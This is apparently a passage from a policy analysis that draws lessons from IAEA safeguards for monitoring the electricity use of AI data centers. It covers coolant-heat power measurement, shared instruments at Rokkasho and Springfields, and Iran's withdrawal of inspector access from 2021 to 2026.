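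Inspectors could try to estimate the power from radiation, but operators of research reactors can rearrange the core, which changes the radiation around it. The monitor instead measures the water that carries heat away from the core. An ultrasonic sensor on the cooling pipe measures the water's speed, and other sensors measure its temperature. The power is then:

P = ṁ × c × ΔT

Here, ṁ is the mass of water flowing past each second, c is the heat capacity of water (about 4,180 joules per kilogram per degree Celsius), and ΔT is how much the water warms as it passes through the core.

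For example, if water moves at 2 meters a second through a pipe with an internal cross-section of 0.05 square meters (about 25 centimeters across), 0.1 cubic meters pass each second, or about 100 kilograms. If the water enters the core at 35°C and leaves at 47°C, the power is 100 × 4,180 × 12, or about 5 megawatts. Over a day, the reactor would produce 120 megawatt-hours of heat.

If the operator had declared 5 megawatts but ran the reactor at 7, the temperature difference at the same flow would rise from 12 degrees to nearly 17, and the IAEA would ask why. Inspectors can also use the total energy to estimate whether the reactor could have made a substantial amount of plutonium, but not whether the operator did make it. Similarly, an electricity meter at a data center cannot show what the chips computed.

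The same method could work in a data center, because computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. If water cooled all of Parshall's 32-megawatt site and warmed by 10 degrees, about 770 kilograms would have to flow through every second. The water would also carry heat from chips powered by a hidden cable or generator, if those chips shared the cooling system. The host could keep that heat out of the water by cooling the chips separately or with air.

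Measuring heat would also be less precise than measuring electricity. An error of half a degree in a 10-degree difference would put the result off by 5 percent, or 1.6 megawatts, enough to power about 1,000 chips. The electricity meters that Parshall describes are at least ten times as accurate. A monitor on the cooling water would therefore work better as a check for hidden power supplies than as a substitute for the meter.

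### How much equipment the IAEA has in the field

In 2016, according to Fournier, the IAEA had more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. It also had about 160 unattended monitoring systems, with 700 detectors and other sensors, in more than 40 countries. The number of cameras had grown from 1,133 in 2009.

Remote monitoring expanded faster. The IAEA had connected six systems to its headquarters by 1999, 233 by 2010 and more than 280 by 2014, though one facility can have several systems. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists further expansion of remote monitoring among the agency's priorities.

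By June 2025, the IAEA's register of safeguards equipment listed about 55,600 active items, which had cost more than €259 million. The items were at its headquarters and in 59 countries, and included laboratory and computer equipment as well as instruments in nuclear plants. An inspectorate for AI would have far fewer sites to cover at first, but it would need the same kinds of workshops, spare parts and trained technicians.

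### Who consents, who pays and what the host can refuse

A state consents to IAEA monitoring in general when it signs a safeguards agreement, and 191 states had one in force in June 2025. The state and the IAEA then work out the details for each plant in further documents. All types of safeguards agreement require the state to cooperate, and the IAEA says that states must help install, maintain and repair its equipment.

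States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Most of the governments that have accepted IAEA monitors had already agreed to open their whole nuclear industry to inspection in this way. The treaty does not require this of the five nuclear-armed states it recognizes, which include the United States and China, but they have volunteered some of their civilian facilities. This makes the IAEA a weaker precedent for AI than it appears from its numbers, since the United States and China would be the most important parties to an agreement on data centers.

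The IAEA and the host state can divide the costs in different ways. The IAEA normally supplies the instruments. In one model clause, the state pays for installation, electricity and communications. In another arrangement, the IAEA maintains the monitoring equipment and the state is responsible for the communications equipment. Running costs can be low, and the IAEA compared the monthly cost of a typical remote connection to that of home internet service. Installation costs can be harder to settle, and in 2025 the IAEA and Canada were still discussing who would pay for new equipment at some Canadian facilities, although Canada supports the project.

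Remote transmission is negotiable, so the host can refuse to let the data leave the plant or the country. Tolk and colleagues also treat remote access for repairs and software updates as requiring the operator's agreement. The host can insist that the equipment meet its electrical and safety rules, and the operator can check that it will not interfere with the plant. But if the data stay at the plant, the operator cannot postpone the inspectors' review of them there.

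## Sharing instruments with the operator: the IAEA's joint-use equipment

In some large, automated nuclear plants, the IAEA shares measuring instruments with the plant's operator, the host state's own nuclear inspectors, or both. It calls these instruments joint-use equipment. If inspectors at a data center took their readings from the utility's billing meter or the data center operator's power sensors, they would be relying on joint-use equipment too.

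### Why the IAEA shares instruments

The reasons for sharing are mostly practical. Tolk and Zendel (2009) explain in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* that automated plants need sophisticated and often expensive instruments inside the areas where they process nuclear material. If the operator already has a gauge on a tank, there may be no room for a second one, and installing and servicing it would expose technicians to more radiation. Sharing the gauge also divides the cost and can burden the plant less.

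The IAEA also has a legal reason to share instruments. Its standard agreement with states without nuclear weapons requires it to make full use of the state's own system for tracking nuclear material and to avoid unnecessary duplication. A state could cite this duty if the agency asked to install an instrument that only duplicated an existing one's measurements.

The main drawback of joint use is that the IAEA's conclusions may no longer be independent. The agency is supposed to check the operator's figures, and it can't do that properly if the operator can influence the instrument that produces both sets. An operator that shares an instrument also knows exactly how it performs, including the smallest loss it can detect. Protecting the instrument against the operator can cost more than sharing it saves.

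### The conditions for sharing

The head of the IAEA's safeguards department has to approve each joint-use arrangement. Every IAEA instrument undergoes a review, but experts must also look for weaknesses in a shared instrument as the parties will use it. An instrument that is secure when only the IAEA can read it may become vulnerable once a cable connects it to the operator's control room.

The IAEA then closes the equipment with its own seals or with common seals shared with the other party, which can then open the equipment only when someone from the IAEA is present. The IAEA must approve and install every software update, and Tolk and colleagues add that its staff do all maintenance on parts that affect security. This saves the operator money, but if a shared scale breaks at night, the operator may have to wait for the IAEA before anyone can repair it.

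These rules follow from the opponent the IAEA assumes, which Tolk and Zendel call the "National Level Threat". This opponent knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys. It can probably get a copy of the equipment to practice on, and it can manufacture an exact replacement for an enclosure it damages while breaking in. It may know of undisclosed software flaws. It can reach every cable outside the sealed enclosures and pick up electromagnetic signals that reveal when an instrument is taking a reading. It can also make a detector give a false result without tampering with it, by placing shielding or a radioactive source nearby.

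A state that runs its own grid would have similar advantages over a meter in a data center, since it could buy the same model to practice on and rearrange the wiring around the installed one.

The IAEA can accept a shared instrument that does not meet all the requirements if the parties agree on extra measures to compensate. It can also use data from operator instruments that it does not trust, but only to check whether the data are consistent with its other information.

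### Why the operator has to declare first

In almost every joint-use arrangement, the IAEA shares some of its data with the other party. But it should not share a measurement until the operator has declared its own figure. Otherwise the operator could adjust its declaration to exploit the instrument's error.

Suppose a tank contains 100 kilograms of plutonium, but the shared instrument reads 99.2 because it is slightly inaccurate. An operator that saw this reading could declare 99.2 kilograms and remove the other 0.8. The declaration would then match both the reading and the amount of plutonium left in the tank.

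If the operator had to declare first, it would not know whether the instrument would read high or low. It could still declare 99.2 kilograms and plan to steal the difference, but if the instrument then read 100.8, the figures would be 1.6 kilograms apart and inspectors would want to know why.

Random errors tend to cancel out over many measurements, so a constant error is more dangerous. If an instrument always read 0.8 percent low at a plant that produced 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an operator that knew this could remove 64 kilograms a year without creating a discrepancy. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb.

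The IAEA used a related method in 1997 and 1998 at an American plant that was diluting highly enriched uranium. The IAEA sealed a "mailbox" computer, and the operator used it to record the weights of its uranium cylinders and the times when workers connected and disconnected them. Inspectors then arrived at short notice to check the entries. Because the operator had already entered its figures, it could not tailor them to the inspection.

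Withholding an instrument's data also hides its failures from the operator. An operator that sees the data stop knows the instrument has failed and could take advantage of the gap, which Tolk and Zendel consider a particular problem with seals. They also warn about sensors that trigger a camera. If the operator could see the trigger signal, it could find out how much movement fails to set off the camera.

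Tolk and colleagues say that joint use may not suit operators who need the readings immediately to run their plants. A suspicious host would object to the delay in receiving data for a different reason, because it would want to read every message before it left the country. The delay is compatible with that demand if the operator submits its own figure for the day and then receives the inspectors' data before anyone sends it abroad.

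### Sharing on a large scale at Rokkasho

The IAEA's most ambitious attempt at sharing instruments was at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan, which Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) built to dissolve used reactor fuel and extract its plutonium. According to Fournier, the plant can process 800 tonnes of uranium a year and recover 8 tonnes of plutonium. A 1 percent error in measuring that plutonium would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA associates with one bomb. Inspectors therefore had to monitor the process continuously as well as measure the totals.

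From 1988 to 1992, more than 50 experts from five countries, the IAEA and the European Commission discussed how to do this. They preferred independent instruments but expected that limited space and money would sometimes force the IAEA to use the operator's. They said the agency would then have to authenticate the operator's instruments.

*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that the plant ended up with more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. It sorts the instruments into 18 groups. Twelve were for the IAEA and Japan's government inspectors to share, and another five were for them to share with JNFL. The last group, portable equipment for checking bottles of uranium, was not for joint use.

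The plant's tank monitoring shows how the parties decided what to share. Each tank has tubes that blow air into the liquid. The deeper the liquid, the more pressure the air needs to escape, so a pressure gauge on the tubes can measure how full the tank is. On the 12 most important tanks, the inspectors had their own gauges, which could measure volume to within 0.05 percent but still depended on the plant's tubes. On 80 less important tanks, they used JNFL's gauges and split the signal, sending one copy to the operator and another to the inspectors' own cabinet.

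Sealed enclosures and encryption could protect the data on the way to the inspectors, but the inspectors also had to find out whether the operator's gauges gave correct readings. They could test a gauge against a portable one, check the cables for alterations, or take samples at random and at short notice.

They could also compare neighboring tanks. If 500 liters left one tank and only 480 arrived in the next, software would raise an alarm. To hide the missing 20 liters, an operator would have to falsify both readings and keep them consistent with the rest of the plant.

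JNFL's sampling system sent small containers of liquid through pneumatic tubes at 20 meters a second, so inspectors could not follow a container to make sure nobody swapped it. They installed their own detectors along the tubes and recorded how long each trip took, so an unexplained delay would stand out. The samples went to an on-site laboratory that the IAEA and Japan shared, with procedures meant to let each reach its own results.

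### What sharing at Rokkasho cost

*Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, which JNFL staff helped write, says that the company wanted to reduce the costs of installing and maintaining equipment, and that after studying the options it adopted signal splitting to share instruments.

Ehinger and Johnson give a less favorable account. Most of the installed systems were designed with few or no authentication features, and adding them later raised the total cost significantly. The cost of authenticating one instrument, which measured plutonium in waste drums, was so high that the inspectors gave up on sharing it and used a standard IAEA detector. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own and control the measuring equipment. They strongly recommend that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have independent instruments wherever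 possible, though they accept that a lack of space will always make some sharing necessary.

Both accounts can be right, because the operator may have saved on instruments while the project as a whole spent more on authentication. Neither gives a total that would settle the question. The instruments have had less use than their age suggests. Safeguards at the plant began in March 2006, but *Rokkasho Redux*, published by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific policy experts, criticizes the long postponement of the plant's opening.

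The IAEA and Japan are nevertheless preparing a similar shared system for J-MOX, a neighboring plant that will make reactor fuel from Rokkasho's plutonium. *J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, describes more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras, with ownership divided among the IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL. This time, a joint committee has reviewed the shared equipment since 2006, at each stage from design to testing. The IAEA still had to work out how to split and authenticate the signals from one of JNFL's systems, which measures material left inside sealed work cabinets.

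### Disagreements and complaints

The recorded disagreements at Rokkasho were mostly about design and money. The IAEA received early plans of the plant, which should have let it ask for changes. But JNFL found changes very difficult because of its contracts, and the IAEA could not yet say exactly what it needed.

The most expensive recorded problem was in the tank where the plant first measures dissolved fuel accurately. JNFL had put sheaths around the air tubes to hold them steady. During tests, air collected under the sheaths and distorted the pressure readings, although the Japanese had built and tested an exact copy of the tank. The IAEA asked for a change, and JNFL had to cut the sheaths away at great cost. Cryptography would not have revealed this fault, because the gauges correctly measured a misleading pressure.

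The parties also designed their data systems too late. JNFL had to change how it formatted and sent its declarations to suit the IAEA's software. Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, call this "a costly and frustrating experience" for all three parties. At Tokai, an older Japanese reprocessing plant, the IAEA had trouble getting process information because the operator often considered it a commercial secret.

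None of these cases involved an operator blocking access to a shared instrument, repairing one without permission or withholding its data. Johnson, Iwamoto and colleagues (2016) say in *Collaboration Between the IAEA, Japan State Authorities, and JNFL* that the parties could not have reached agreement without close cooperation. But people from the IAEA, JNFL and the laboratories that support the agency wrote most of these accounts, often as advice for future projects, so they may have left out more serious quarrels.

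Tolk and Zendel say that the IAEA's partners are often frustrated by the limits on access and data, and ask, "Why don't you trust us?" They do not connect this complaint with any particular plant, so it is not evidence of a specific dispute. They answer that the trust these partners want would often let the partners alter the equipment or its data. Only the IAEA's director general could authorize that.

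Tolk and Zendel write that where the IAEA's equipment or data is inadequately protected, the only valid answer to whether anyone has ever tampered with it is "I don't know". The lack of recorded tampering with shared instruments is therefore weak evidence that operators have not tried it.

### Copying an operator's data at Springfields

Sandia and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, have tested a cheaper way to share an existing instrument. Their Enhanced Data Authentication System is a small box on the cable between an operator's sensor and computer. The original signal passes straight through to the computer. The box copies the signal, adds the time and a packet number, signs and encrypts the copy, and sends it to the inspectors.

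Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, set out what each side needed from the box. The operator wanted a guarantee that the box could not disrupt the plant, even if the box lost power. The box's electronics therefore let data flow only toward the inspectors, and the operator can disconnect it at any time. The inspectors wanted an exact copy of the data, and they needed to be able to interpret it the same way the operator did. A perfect copy of the word "off" would be useless if the operator had secretly agreed with its staff that "off" meant "on".

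The trial took place in 2015 at Westinghouse's Springfields nuclear fuel factory in Britain. At an entrance where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride arrived and left, one box copied data from a barcode scanner and another copied data from a scale. Over nine months, the boxes recorded 698 barcode readings and 663 weights. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, reports that all of them matched the operator's records. Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant.

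These results show that the boxes copied data accurately, but not that the scale was right, because the boxes' data were compared with the operator's own records. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, explain that the scale sent its signal to a weighing terminal, and the box copied the terminal's output. A dishonest operator could have altered the terminal, and the box would have signed the false weights. Both sides had agreed to put the box there for the trial, but inspectors would be better protected against tampering if it were as close to the sensor as possible.

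Inspectors can learn a lot by combining even simple data. If a cylinder's barcode appears twice with different weights, they can calculate how much uranium was added or removed. Over time they could estimate how much the factory was processing and which cylinders were inside. Thomas and his colleagues acknowledged that an operator might consider some of this sensitive.

The trial also exposed weaknesses in the box (Hymel and Thomas, 2016, *EDAS Technology and Commercialization*). Its clock reset whenever it lost power, it could not detect when someone disconnected the operator's cable, and it needed a tamper-indicating enclosure to protect its keys. The next version had a battery-backed clock, detected disconnected cables and could destroy its keys in about 50 microseconds. Its parts cost roughly $370 when Sandia made ten. *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context* (Thomas, 2016)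 presents the system as an addition to inspectors' own instruments, not a replacement.

### The billing meter as joint-use equipment

Inspectors could share a utility's billing meter, which is already in place, but where the state runs the grid, the utility's own seals and passwords would not protect them against tampering.

Under the IAEA's rules, the inspectorate would have to put its own seals on the meter and the wiring that carries measurements to it. The meter would also need to sign its readings before they left the sealed case, using a key the utility did not have. If the meter could not sign them, inspectors could attach a copying box like the one at Springfields. The box would also have to be inside the seals, or the utility could feed it false readings.

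These changes would restrict what the utility could do with its own meter. Its technicians could not open the case without an inspector, and its engineers could not update the software without the inspectorate's approval. If the meter failed, the utility would want to replace it at once to keep billing the customer. The parties would need to agree beforehand on a sealed spare or some other way to cover the gap.

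Inspectors would also need to check the meter's accuracy. They could arrive at short notice with a portable meter and measure the same cable, much as inspectors at Rokkasho could test the operator's pressure gauges. Independent experts would have to review the whole arrangement on the assumption that the utility and the government were working together to defeat it.

The inspectorate might find it simpler to install its own meter than to share the operator's. The reasons for sharing instruments at Rokkasho are much weaker at a data center's grid connection, where there is no radiation and a few meters can measure the whole supply. The host might still object to a second meter as needless duplication, as a state could under an IAEA agreement. The inspectorate could reply that the second meter would not be a duplicate, because a different government would control it.

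The case for sharing is stronger inside the building. A large data center may have thousands of power sensors in its servers and distribution equipment, and inspectors could not easily install and maintain a second set. They could put copying boxes on some of the cables that carry the sensors' data, but the boxes would not show whether the readings were true. The operator might also refuse to share detailed readings that revealed what its chips were doing. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) suggests concentrating on places where the operator's data are unlikely to be sensitive, such as the cranes in a plant that packs used fuel for burial. In a data center, the total power reading for a room or a large group of servers might be easier to share than readings from each chip.

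Inspectors could also use the internal readings to check their own meter, even without trusting those readings. If the meter at the grid connection showed 32 megawatts and the operator's sensors accounted for only 29, the operator would have to explain the other 3. Ehinger and Johnson describe a similar check at a small German reprocessing plant that operated from 1971 to 1990. Inspectors there copied readings from paper charts for 25 tanks, and the operator would have had to work hard to falsify several charts consistently. A data center's records are easier to falsify because one program could alter thousands of digital readings at once. Inspectors would therefore have to measure some randomly chosen servers themselves.

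The delayed-data rule would make little difference to a good electricity meter. At a site drawing 32 megawatts, an error of 0.5 percent is 160 kilowatts, enough to run about 100 of its 20,000 chips. The rule would be more useful for the operator's account of what the chips were doing, because the same electricity use can fit many different programs. The operator has its own power sensors, so hiding the inspectors' readings would not stop it from inventing a program that matched them. But it could be required to enter its planned work into a sealed computer before the work began, as operators enter uranium weights into the IAEA's mailbox. It would then have to commit to an account before it knew which jobs the inspectors would check.

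## Iran: what happens when the host withdraws access to the instruments

Iran has withdrawn the IAEA's access in stages since 2021, unlike the operators at Rokkasho, who argued with the agency over design and cost but kept letting its inspectors in. Iran first withheld the recordings made by the agency's instruments, then told the agency to remove many of the instruments. Since the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, it has kept inspectors out of most of its nuclear sites.

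Iran's basic safeguards agreement with the IAEA dates from 1974. In 2015 it also agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. That deal let the IAEA install extra instruments, including the online enrichment monitor at Natanz, a flow monitor at a plant that makes heavy water (used in some reactors that produce plutonium), and cameras where Iran made centrifuge parts. President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018. According to CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026), Iran kept meeting the deal's access requirements until mid-2019.

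### Recordings that stayed in Iran

In February 2021, under a new law, Iran stopped accepting the extra monitoring, but it reached a compromise with the IAEA two days before the change took effect. The instruments would keep running for up to three months, and Iran would hold the recordings. In a statement carried by the Iranian broadcaster Press TV (2021), the country's atomic energy organization promised to share the recordings if other governments fully lifted their sanctions within the three months, and said it would otherwise "erase them forever".

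The IAEA could accept this arrangement because it might later see what it had missed and restore continuity of knowledge. But the arrangement also gave Iran something to bargain with, and the recordings became more valuable every month because the IAEA had no equally good evidence of what happened in the workshops during that time.

The terms soon became unclear. In May, Iran and the agency agreed to continue for another month. Four days later, Iran wrote that it had not extended the understanding and had merely decided to keep the recordings for up to a month. When that month ended, Iran did not answer the agency's letters. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), one of a series with that title, says the agency had only "informal indications" that its equipment was still running.

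The IAEA normally services equipment that does not regularly send data to headquarters at least every three months. In Iran, inspectors could not replace the storage media or check the instruments from late May until September 20, almost four months. Iran then let them service the equipment everywhere except at one workshop, and the recordings stayed in the country under both IAEA and Iranian seals.

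An electricity meter could run unattended for longer than a camera because its readings take up less storage. A meter that took a reading every 15 minutes would record 35,040 a year, which would fit in less than a megabyte. But after a year without a visit, inspectors would still have to establish that the meter had worked throughout and that nobody had tampered with it.

### The damaged cameras at Karaj

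The workshop that inspectors could not enter was in Karaj, west of Tehran. It made rotor tubes, the cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints between sections of a tube. The IAEA had four cameras there. On June 23, 2021, an apparent act of sabotage damaged the workshop. Iran blamed Israel and took the cameras down.

Inspectors did not see the cameras until September 4. One was in pieces, another had severe damage and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed them without examining the contents. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing, and the IAEA later noted that the remains did not include even fragments of them.

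Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* recounts that Iran's atomic energy organization insisted the sabotage had destroyed the records. AFP's *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data* (2021) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, doubted that explanation. The absence of fragments from the unit supports his doubt, but it does not prove that Iran hid the unit. Iran had kept the wreckage for ten weeks before inspectors saw it, so nobody outside Iran could tell what the explosion had destroyed and what someone had removed afterward. Seals are much less useful when an attack has destroyed the instrument and the host has cleared away the remains.

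In October, Iran told the IAEA that its security and judicial authorities were investigating whether "terrorists" had used the agency's cameras to attack the workshop. Iran asked the agency to waive the cameras' immunity, the legal protection that stops a host from searching or seizing IAEA property.

Grossi rejected the accusation, replying that the IAEA's cameras were ordinary commercial models that the agency checked on delivery and tracked from then on. He kept their immunity in place but offered to let Iranian officials inspect them with IAEA staff present. According to The Jerusalem Post, he showed journalists one of the cameras in December and said that a cyberattack was impossible because it was not connected to a network, and that physical tampering would leave a trace. He called the allegation "simply absurd", and TribLive reported that Iran had offered no evidence for it.

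Iran and the IAEA settled the dispute on December 15. The IAEA agreed to give Iran a sample camera and technical information about it, which Iranian security officials would analyze in front of inspectors. In return, Iran would let the agency install new cameras at Karaj by the end of the month. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization, told IRNA (2021), the state news agency, that the two sides had agreed on a sample because Iran could not open the cameras without the IAEA's consent.

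Examining a sample camera can show how that type works, but not whether someone had altered the four cameras at Karaj. Even so, Iran let the IAEA install the replacements that month and later allowed more cameras at new workshops in Isfahan and Natanz. Iran would probably not have done so if its experts had found a hidden transmitter. The Soviets had examined sample neutron detectors before accepting them at their missile bases, whereas Iran examined the sample camera after an attack, when it was already accusing the inspectors of helping saboteurs.

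The dispute kept cameras out of the workshop for about six months. The IAEA could not rule out that Iran had made centrifuge parts there during that time.

### What a host can reasonably fear from a foreign sensor

An honest host could share some of Iran's worries. Even a camera with no hidden functions can record the layout of a workshop, the position of its machines and the hours when people are there. A saboteur who obtained the pictures could use them.

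Grossi's reply addressed hacking and tampering, but not a possible leak at the IAEA's headquarters. The Karaj recordings from the four months before the attack could not have leaked that way, because they had never left Iran. Earlier pictures could have, though there is no public evidence that they did.

Iran raised the issue of leaks more directly after the attacks of June 2025. Charter97's *Iran Bans IAEA Chief From Its Nuclear Facilities*, which relays a Politico story, quotes a deputy speaker of Iran's parliament as saying that Iran was banning the agency's cameras because Israel had obtained "sensitive data" from nuclear sites. The article includes no evidence for the claim.

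A host also has to trust the people who read an instrument's data. In 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran cited the offer in a letter to the IAEA stressing the need for confidentiality. That much money could tempt an inspector as well as an Iranian official to disclose information, and seals and signatures can't prevent that.

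The location of a declared data center is already known, but up-to-date meter readings would also show when the site was busiest. After an attack, they would show how much of it was still working and how quickly the operator was repairing it. A host that expected an attack would have good reason to object to sending meter readings abroad every few minutes.

### The removals of June 2022

On June 8, 2022, Iran told the IAEA that it was ending the rest of the monitoring under the 2015 deal. Over the next few days, the agency's own inspectors took down 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor at Natanz and the flow monitor at the heavy-water plant. They left the equipment and its recordings in storage in Iran, under the IAEA's seals.

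About 40 other cameras stayed in place because Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement covered them, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Iran therefore distinguished at this stage between instruments it had accepted voluntarily and those it was legally required to accept.

The IAEA said it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the earlier recordings if they stayed under seal and it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks. It warned that after a longer gap it would need much stricter inspections.

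By September, more than 12 weeks had passed, and the IAEA described what it would take to close the gap in its records. Iran would have to hand over all its own records for the missing period, and inspectors would have to confirm that they were consistent. The agency would also need additional inspection measures, and would have to find out whether the sealed recordings from 2021 and 2022 were complete and accurate. Even if all this went well, it would face "considerable challenges" in confirming how many centrifuges and how much heavy water Iran had.

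### From the June 2025 attacks to November 2026

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that morning, and the visit never took place. The United States struck three sites on June 22.

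The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. Iran's law suspending cooperation followed on July 2. The break in monitoring therefore began with the attacks, and Iran then prolonged it. Grossi maintained that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement in Cairo on September 9 for resuming inspections. Iran agreed to report on the bombed sites and their nuclear material as soon as possible, and the IAEA agreed to give advance notice of inspections at undamaged sites. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency immediately announced eleven inspections at undamaged facilities in Tehran and Isfahan, but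 Iran at first allowed only one. By mid-November inspectors had visited four facilities in Tehran and the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, but none of the bombed sites.

On November 20 the IAEA's board asked for information on Iran's enriched uranium and centrifuges. Iran declared the Cairo arrangement terminated the same day.

Without its instruments, the IAEA had to rely on satellite pictures. In February 2026 it saw vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The pictures could not show what the vehicles were carrying, and Iran did not let inspectors in to check.

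Grossi also advised American and Iranian negotiators at indirect talks in Geneva that month. On February 28, two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and striking some nuclear sites. The IAEA again stopped its inspections. It returned to Bushehr in June and September 2026, but not to any other site.

In September the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with 23 members in favor and Russia, China and Niger against. Britain, France, Germany and the United States had proposed the resolution. Observers considered the move largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto sanctions (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran had a legal obligation to give the IAEA access.

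The IAEA's next report, on November 13, encouraged "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. But the agency also said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material out of weapons. It was "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), and still did not know exactly where the plant was.

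Six days later, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented visits to the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

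### Whether monitoring can continue under military threat

Iran says it will fully resume its safeguards obligations once conditions permit, but that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. Much of this argument is reasonable. Iran's attackers struck once on the day of a planned inspection and once just after negotiations in which the head of the IAEA took part. IAEA member states have declared in past resolutions that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. The IAEA also acknowledges that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation".

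The information inspectors want could also help Iran's attackers. Inspectors have asked where Iran keeps its highly enriched uranium, which is what an attacker would most like to know. The United States belongs to the IAEA and sits on its board. The agency's reports on Iran are confidential when it first circulates them, yet Reuters and the Associated Press saw the November report the day member states received it. The Western governments argue that inspectors face no technical obstacle, but that does not address this concern.

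But the threat of attack explains only part of Iran's conduct. Iran began withholding recordings in February 2021, before the explosion at Karaj, and made their release depend on the lifting of sanctions. The June 2025 attacks left thirteen of its declared facilities undamaged, and Iran opened several of them to inspectors that autumn while still under threat.

Bushehr is an even clearer exception. Iran reported four attacks on the site in March and April 2026, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) notes damage to a structure about 350 meters from the reactor. Inspectors were back in June. The reactor runs on Russian fuel and its location is well known, so an inspection there reveals little that an attacker could use. Iran seems able to accept inspections under threat when they expose nothing it wants to hide or protect. This is consistent with its security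 argument, but also with an attempt to conceal its uranium.

Two states that agreed to meter each other's data centers might face a similar problem in a crisis. Either could claim that the other was using the readings to choose targets, and inspectors could not easily tell whether the claim was sincere.

### What inspectors can work out after a gap

North Korea broke with the IAEA more abruptly. In December 2002 it removed the agency's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear site, which held about 8,000 used fuel rods. It then expelled the inspectors, and the next month it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It later said it had extracted the plutonium from the rods, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. Inspectors came back in 2007, but in April 2009 North Korea made them remove their seals, switch off their cameras and leave. It carried out a second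 nuclear test in May. Other governments knew almost at once that monitoring had ended, but they could only estimate how much plutonium North Korea had made without inspectors present.

The IAEA knew exactly when its record in Iran stopped in June 2022, because its own staff took the cameras down, but it did not know what the workshops made afterward. How well inspectors can fill such a gap depends on whether the hidden activity leaves something they can measure later.

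Enriched uranium is the easier case. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began, and the agency had verified all but 8 kilograms. It aims to check such material every month, so by November 2026 it had missed about 17 checks. If Iran let inspectors in, they could still weigh the uranium and measure its enrichment. Finding all of it would answer the most urgent question. But if 50 kilograms were missing, Iran could say that the bombing had buried or scattered it, and inspectors might be unable to prove otherwise.

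Centrifuges are harder, because inspectors can count the ones Iran shows them but not the ones it hides. They can only calculate an upper limit:

largest possible number = last confirmed number + fastest production rate × length of the gap

Suppose a workshop could make at most ten centrifuges a day. Iran might then have 280 centrifuges that inspectors had not seen after a four-week gap, and 7,300 after two years. This may be why the IAEA thought it could cope with a gap of three to four weeks but not a much longer one. The calculation also assumes that Iran built no second workshop. In June 2026 the IAEA could not give a figure for how many centrifuges Iran had.

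Electricity leaves even less to measure, because the heat it turns into soon disperses. A training run produces an AI system, but that system is a set of files the operator can copy elsewhere and delete from the site. Power plants keep records of the fuel they burn and the electricity they supply, but the host state would control those records too.

Inspectors could still set an upper limit on the energy used during a gap in metering by multiplying the site's maximum power by the length of the gap. At Parshall's 32-megawatt site, a 30-day gap could hide up to about 23,000 megawatt-hours. That is about 4 percent of the energy for the two-year run of 10^27 FLOP, or enough for about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors could rely on this limit only if they knew that the host had not added chips or power cables during the gap.

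If the host kept inspectors away from a sealed meter but left it running, they could still read the total when they returned, much as the IAEA could in principle have used the recordings Iran held under seal in 2021. There would be no total to recover if the host had disconnected the meter.

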